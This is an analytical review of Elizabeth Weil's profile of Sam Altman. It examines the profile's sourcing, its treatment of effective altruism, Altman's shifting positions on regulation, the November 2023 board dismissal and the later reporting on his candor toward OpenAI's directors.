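On the day of the film poll, Altman also tweeted a theory of creativity. He wrote that everything "creative" is a remix of the past, "plus epsilon", times the quality of the feedback loop and the number of iterations. (Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.) He added that people make the mistake of concentrating on epsilon, when they would do better to increase the quality and the number of iterations. Noah Giansiracusa, who teaches mathematics and data science at Bentley University, told Weil he had read this repeatedly and still couldn't parse it. He couldn't tell whether Altman meant C = R + εQN or C = (R + ε)QN, where C is creative things, R is the remix, Q is quality and N is the number of iterations.

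Altman's advice to favor Q and N over epsilon more or less requires the second formula. In the first, doubling epsilon has the same effect as doubling Q or N, so there is no reason to prefer the other two. In the second, doubling a tiny epsilon hardly changes the total, while doubling Q or N doubles it. The second formula is also more insulting to artists, because it allows any amount of creativity even when epsilon is zero, provided there is enough remixing.

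Weil is still right to call this "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's word for mathematical language used to mislead. Nobody can measure the quality of a feedback loop or multiply a remix by it. She also points out that the theory was convenient, because Michael Chabon and other writers were suing OpenAI for training its models on their books. But she goes too far when she says Altman was arguing that creativity doesn't really exist. She also first describes the use of stolen work as an allegation, but later refers to "stolen data" as fact.

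Weil barely comments on a much better example of hype. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, a 2021 essay, Altman imagined a world in which housing, food, education and everything else halved in price every two years "for decades". He was describing an aspiration, but you can check the arithmetic. Over two decades, prices would halve ten times, bringing a $500,000 house down to about $490.

Weil also makes large claims about AI. She writes that, at a minimum, it will upend politics, labor, the military, education and three other areas of life. As evidence, she cites worry about deepfakes in the 2024 election and AI's role in the Hollywood writers' strike.

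### "I want him pressed"

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told Weil that she wants Altman "pressed." Her case against him is based on what the AI industry is already doing. She says it is laying claim to the creative work of millions or billions of people and using it to build systems that undermine their livelihoods. She adds that the Kenyan workers who help keep the products' output polite still suffer from PTSD. She is angry, too, that women "got in the room for a second" in technology and were told to get out once they started speaking.

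Weil sat with Altman in a soundproof room, so she was in a good position to press him. The only question she reports asking there is what he had done in the past 24 hours. The profile includes no reply from Altman to the objections Whittaker, Khlaaf and Sadowski made to his proposal, and no sign that Weil raised them with him. It includes his denial that he jokes about becoming the world's first trillionaire, but the objections deserved at least as much room.

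Weil is more generous about Altman's manner. She found him charming, earnest and goofier than she expected, and she calls him likable. She also says some of the hostility toward him is "undoubtedly" jealousy, a claim supported by an anonymous venture capitalist's remark that he is smart "for a flyover-state community college".

Weil thinks the hostility comes mostly from anger at a tech culture that has gone back to being a white men's club. Whittaker is good evidence for that. The other main source, a Black entrepreneur who spent 15 years trying to get in, names "Elon and Peter", not Altman. The complaint about Silicon Valley is serious, but Weil doesn't show how much of it applies to Altman.

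Weil also lets Altman be candid. "Stuff is going to be lost here," he told her, and he said people don't want to hear a story in which they are the casualty. In Munich he asked an audience whether OpenAI should release its next model for anyone to use and modify. The audience answered with a resounding yes, and he said OpenAI was definitely not going to do that. Weil presents this as evidence that his consultations are empty, which seems right, though his answer was also more honest than pretending to consider the idea. The line under the print profile's headline is about whether "we know enough about him", but by the end the problem is less that he hides the losses than that other people will suffer them.

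### Who gets to speak

The named critics are Sadowski, Khlaaf, Giansiracusa, Whittaker and Malcolm Harris, who wrote *Palo Alto* and compares Altman to a child in an adult's body from a 1990s film. Most of the insiders are anonymous, including a friend who calls Altman "the most ambitious person I know who is still sane" and a former colleague who told Weil that amorality sometimes distinguishes a winning chief executive. Weil says that almost everybody in tech she interviewed withheld their names because they feared Altman's power. That fear is plausible, given how many start-ups and investors he dealt with at Y Combinator, but the anonymity leaves readers unable to weigh their opinions.

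Documents would have strengthened Weil's profile. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the question of Altman's trustworthiness in the New Yorker, drawing on internal papers and more than 100 interviews. According to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the papers included memos by Sutskever and other senior figures alleging a pattern of misleading statements, particularly about safety and governance. Such memos are much stronger evidence than a former colleague's general remark about amorality.

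Nobody in the profile gives an argument that AI might cause human extinction. Altman, who sells the product, warns of it, and his critics explain why he might be doing so. Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears, though both had signed the extinction statement. Someone with their views could have explained the argument to Weil and might also, like the LessWrong commenter, have criticized Altman more harshly than Sadowski did.

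### Effective altruism

Weil connects the fear of AI with effective altruism, and gets the connection partly wrong. She writes that Altman "embraced" the philosophy and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 "from deep within this framework", but she quotes nobody and cites no document to support this. The Ringer's *OpenAI Tried to Fire Sam Altman. It Only Made Him More Powerful*, published in November 2023, calls Altman's engagement with the movement "murkier" and notes that some opponents of effective altruism saw him as one of their own.

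As Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts, the fear that AGI would slip out of human control motivated OpenAI's founding, and its founders thought a nonprofit could be trusted with the technology more than Google could. Many effective altruists shared that fear, but people could hold it without joining the movement. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, after it was founded.

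Weil also says OpenAI promised to open-source its research "in line with EA values". Effective altruism doesn't require this, and people who fear dangerous AI have an obvious reason to oppose releasing it openly. She dates OpenAI's pledge to assist a "value aligned" and "safety conscious" rival to the company's founding, but it comes from a charter OpenAI published in 2018.

### Before the removal

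Reactions to the profile's argument about AI are scarce between 25 September and 16 November 2023. A press article of 28 September, recorded in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), took up Altman's phrase "median human" and credited the profile to the New Yorker, apparently by mistake. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, linked to the profile on 6 October in *Who Is OpenAI’s Sam Altman?*. The Lifeboat Foundation (2023), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, reposted the opening that month. Neither post adds any comment. No letter to the magazine, podcast discussion or substantial review from those weeks has surfaced, whereas readers of the Bender profile debated its octopus and bear examples.

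### Altman on regulation since 2023

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Marcus, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called this an about-face. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in "with the vibes". Wildeford's guess explains the change better than Sadowski's argument does, because if Altman risked nothing by asking for an agency that will never exist, he had every reason to keep asking.

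Altman began calling for regulation again in 2026. In February he said in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* reported. In September he asked the UN Security Council for international standards, one day after President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). This closely fits Sadowski's theory that Altman's company supports regulation only when it is sure not to happen. But that same month Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety rules and endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, admitting that the company had not endorsed some of them before. Those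 bills needed only the governor's signature, so the endorsements don't fit the theory.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Altman and Brockman had also suggested a cap on AI progress in May 2023, when they wanted an international body to enforce it.

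## The Altman profile after his removal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced, without giving an example, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it hard for them to do their job.

The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a former robotics executive. They could remove Altman because a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI's business. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in that business but had no seat on the board.

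Read Max's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* recounts what followed day by day. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, quit the same day. By Sunday Altman was back in the office on a visitor's badge, negotiating his return, but that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman. On Monday Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He and about 90 percent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. By Wednesday 22 November Altman had a deal to return, with a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

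### Looking for a reason in the profile

"Not consistently candid" could describe anything from fraud to a misunderstanding about a meeting. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, published before Altman's return, noted that nobody seemed to know what he had concealed, so people gossiped instead. In a second statement, the directors complained of his "lack of transparency", again without an example. Shear then tweeted that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, ruling out a popular explanation without offering another.

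Weil's profile was less than eight weeks old when Altman's directors removed him and said they didn't trust him, so it was an obvious place to look for reasons. It opens at a San Francisco event on mindfulness and technology, where the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield, who meditates with Altman, told the audience, "He has a pure heart." Weil was not reassured, and wrote that it was hard to tell how much people should trust Altman.

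At least one reader seems to have turned to the profile immediately after Altman was fired. In that reader's saved copy, New York Magazine's sidebar links to a news story headed "Why Was Sam Altman Fired as CEO of OpenAI?", posted 14 minutes earlier, which dates the copy to the day of the dismissal.

The press also used the profile that week, though not always to ask whether Altman could be trusted. Hagy (2023), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, a Fortune article of 21 November, cited "the Intelligencer", the magazine's news site, for Altman's unhappiness after selling his first start-up and his ownership of a ranch in Napa and a $27 million house in San Francisco. The directors had just accused Altman of misleading them, but Hagy used the most skeptical recent profile of him for details of his life. No comment by Weil on the removal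 has surfaced.

### The theory about Altman's sister

On the evening of the dismissal, Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive convicted of securities fraud, co-hosted a live audio discussion on Twitter. Katie Baker of The Ringer listened as Shkreli suggested that the firing might be related to Weil's profile, in which Altman's sister Annie spoke about her estrangement from her brothers. The hosts came to think this less likely when well-known people in Silicon Valley began to support Altman publicly.

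That was a weak reason to drop the theory, since Altman's friends had no special knowledge of what the board knew. A better reason was that the directors had complained about what Altman told *them*. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, also wrote in an internal memo that the cause was a breakdown in communication and not "malfeasance". The timing didn't fit either, because the profile had been out for almost eight weeks and Annie Altman had been posting allegations on social media since 2021. Somebody had begun posting a compilation of her public statements online on 7 October. It cites Weil for parts of her history, although the compiler revised it heavily in 2024.

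Weil had reported that Annie Altman and her brother had fallen out over money, and that some of her childhood memories now felt to her like abuse. In January 2025 Annie Altman sued him, alleging sexual abuse, which he and the family deny. Stempel reported for Reuters in March 2026 that a federal judge had dismissed the suit because the time limit had passed, but had let her refile under a different Missouri law and had let Sam Altman countersue for defamation. KSL's *US judge dismisses Sam Altman's sister's sexual abuse lawsuit* reports that the judge dismissed the refiled suit on 20 October because Annie Altman had refused an independent medical examination. Both rulings were procedural, and the court has made no finding on whether the allegations are true. On 21 October, 凤凰网's *山姆·奥特曼再获法律胜利* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Sam Altman's defamation claim was still going ahead.

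### What the directors had against him

Reporters learned a good deal about the board's reasons within days, and none of it concerned Altman's family. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of press extracts, includes a report by the technology journalist Eric Newcomer that some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman was saying. In another extract, from Kali Hays, Sutskever reportedly told staff, as examples, that Altman had given two people the same project and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Employees thought these were poor reasons to fire a chief executive, and on their own they are.

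The New York Times added that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board over a paper she had co-written. He thought it criticized OpenAI's safety efforts while praising those of Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded. His attempt to remove her is more serious, because Toner's job was to supervise him.

Later accounts made the case against him more specific. In *The Optimist* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey describes a board meeting at which Altman said a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found the safety board had approved only one. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) also traces the dismissal to concerns about Altman's behavior that Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took to the outside directors.

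Sutskever had set out his concerns about Altman in memos that Farrow and Marantz later drew on for their New Yorker investigation. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (2026), a summary of that investigation, describes about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, which Sutskever sent to other directors as disappearing messages. He listed "lying" first among Altman's patterns of behavior and alleged that Altman had deceived executives and directors about internal safety protocols. Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed what they already suspected.

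These accusations come from people who wanted Altman gone. Sutskever changed sides within three days, but he withdrew none of the accusations in his public apology. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, found in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

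That last finding is compatible with Sutskever's memos, though it may seem to contradict them. A director can be content with a product's release and still object to being wrongly told that a safety board has approved it. If that was the board's main complaint, then the explanation most people gave in November 2023 was at least partly wrong. The Nation, for example, presented the dismissal as something like a religious schism between people who wanted to race ahead with AI and people who feared it. OpenAI did have such disagreements, but directors on either side would have needed accurate information from the chief executive.

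Weil also had a broader idea of trust than the directors did. She wondered about Altman's motives, his ambition and whether he listened to people unlike himself. The directors' question was whether he told them the truth, which documents can help to answer.

### What Weil missed

Near the end of the profile, Weil lists ways OpenAI had become less open under Altman and then asks, "But what could anybody do?" She never mentions that the board could fire him. She reports that OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary and that critics saw the cap on investors' profits as a matter of "optics", but she does not explain that the nonprofit's directors still controlled the whole company, which was the most important fact about Altman's position that autumn.

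Still, the dismissal lasted only five days. The columnist Dave Lee wrote at the time that the real issue was that a popular co-founder had overturned the directors' decision almost at once, even though he held no stock in the company, not whether the directors were justified. Weil was wrong to imply that nobody had the power to remove Altman, but she was nearly right in practice, because the board could not make his removal last.

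Her account of effective altruism also aged badly. Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed the firing on an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is a derisive name for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Armstrong's theory was crude, but readers of Weil's profile, which described Altman as an effective altruist, would have struggled to make sense of it.

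Weil wrote that Altman left Y Combinator to work on OpenAI full time. Two months later the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Paul Graham, who had chosen Altman to run the firm, had flown from Britain to San Francisco to remove him. Graham has since denied that Y Combinator fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between the two jobs. Since so much of her profile is about whether Altman could be trusted, Weil should at least have mentioned that there was some question about his departure.

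She also doesn't mention Anthropic, the competitor that Dario Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI, though she does mention employees who quit over OpenAI's turn toward profit. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* quotes Newcomer, who asked what, or who, had worried Amodei's group so much and said Altman was certainly central to their decision to leave. By September 2023 Anthropic was well known, and Amodei had signed the same warning about extinction as Altman.

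People were more willing to speak openly after the dismissal. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote under his own name that Altman had lied to him on various occasions and had been deceptive and manipulative toward others. Irving also wrote that Altman "was always nice to me". Weil had found Altman likable too, and called him an "imperialist cloaked in nice". If Irving is right, Weil was right to distrust Altman's charm, and interviewers can learn very little from how pleasant he is.

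Weil uses the idea of empire to describe Altman's ambition, drawing on Jathan Sadowski, who compares Altman's investments to Elon Musk's. Hao applies it to the whole industry, arguing that AI companies take labor and resources much as colonial powers did. She reports on Kenyan workers who sorted disturbing text for OpenAI and on Chileans who opposed data centers. Meredith Whittaker makes part of this argument in a single paragraph of Weil's profile. In Hao's book, the people harmed speak for themselves, and the case against OpenAI no longer depends on Altman's character.

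### Personality and candor

In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, the software developer Manton Reece complained that the New Yorker investigation mostly repeated the "not consistently candid" argument from more than two years before. He thought reporters as talented as Farrow should have looked at where AI is now and what it will do to the economy and society, rather than at "personality quirks and office drama". He expected people who already disliked Altman to treat the article as confirmation.

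Reece had decided not to publish this post. He published it after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and gunfire struck the house a few days later, and he included a warning that the rhetoric around AI had become too extreme and perhaps dangerous. He doesn't show that either attack was connected to the article, but it is reasonable to ask writers to take care when they make one man represent a whole technology, as New York Magazine's headline writers did when they called Altman the Oppenheimer of our age.

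The objection about personality is stronger against Weil than against Farrow and Marantz. Weil's readers learn that Altman worked so hard on his first start-up that he got scurvy, that he races McLarens and that his to-do list ran to 98 pages. They learn much less about what OpenAI's models could do or how the company tested them. Reece is also right that the central accusation was old by 2026, but the memos add a contemporary record of what Sutskever alleged and the material he relied on. In 2023 the accusation had rested largely on anonymous sources and a few public statements like Irving's.

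A good reply to the rest of Reece's complaint is that the candor of somebody in Altman's position is itself a safety question. Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* introduces the subject as a matter for "society's collective future" and not only for the technology business. OpenAI's founders had relied on a board that could overrule the chief executive for the good of humanity. In 2023, the outside directors knew much of what happened at the company only because executives told them. If a chief executive says that a safety review has taken place when it has not, even careful directors will approve things they would otherwise have stopped.

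This reply supports asking whether Altman's statements to his board, regulators and customers were true, and asking the same of the people who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't make his cars or his manners relevant. Complete honesty also wouldn't make a dangerous system safe, since an executive could describe the risk accurately and build the system anyway.
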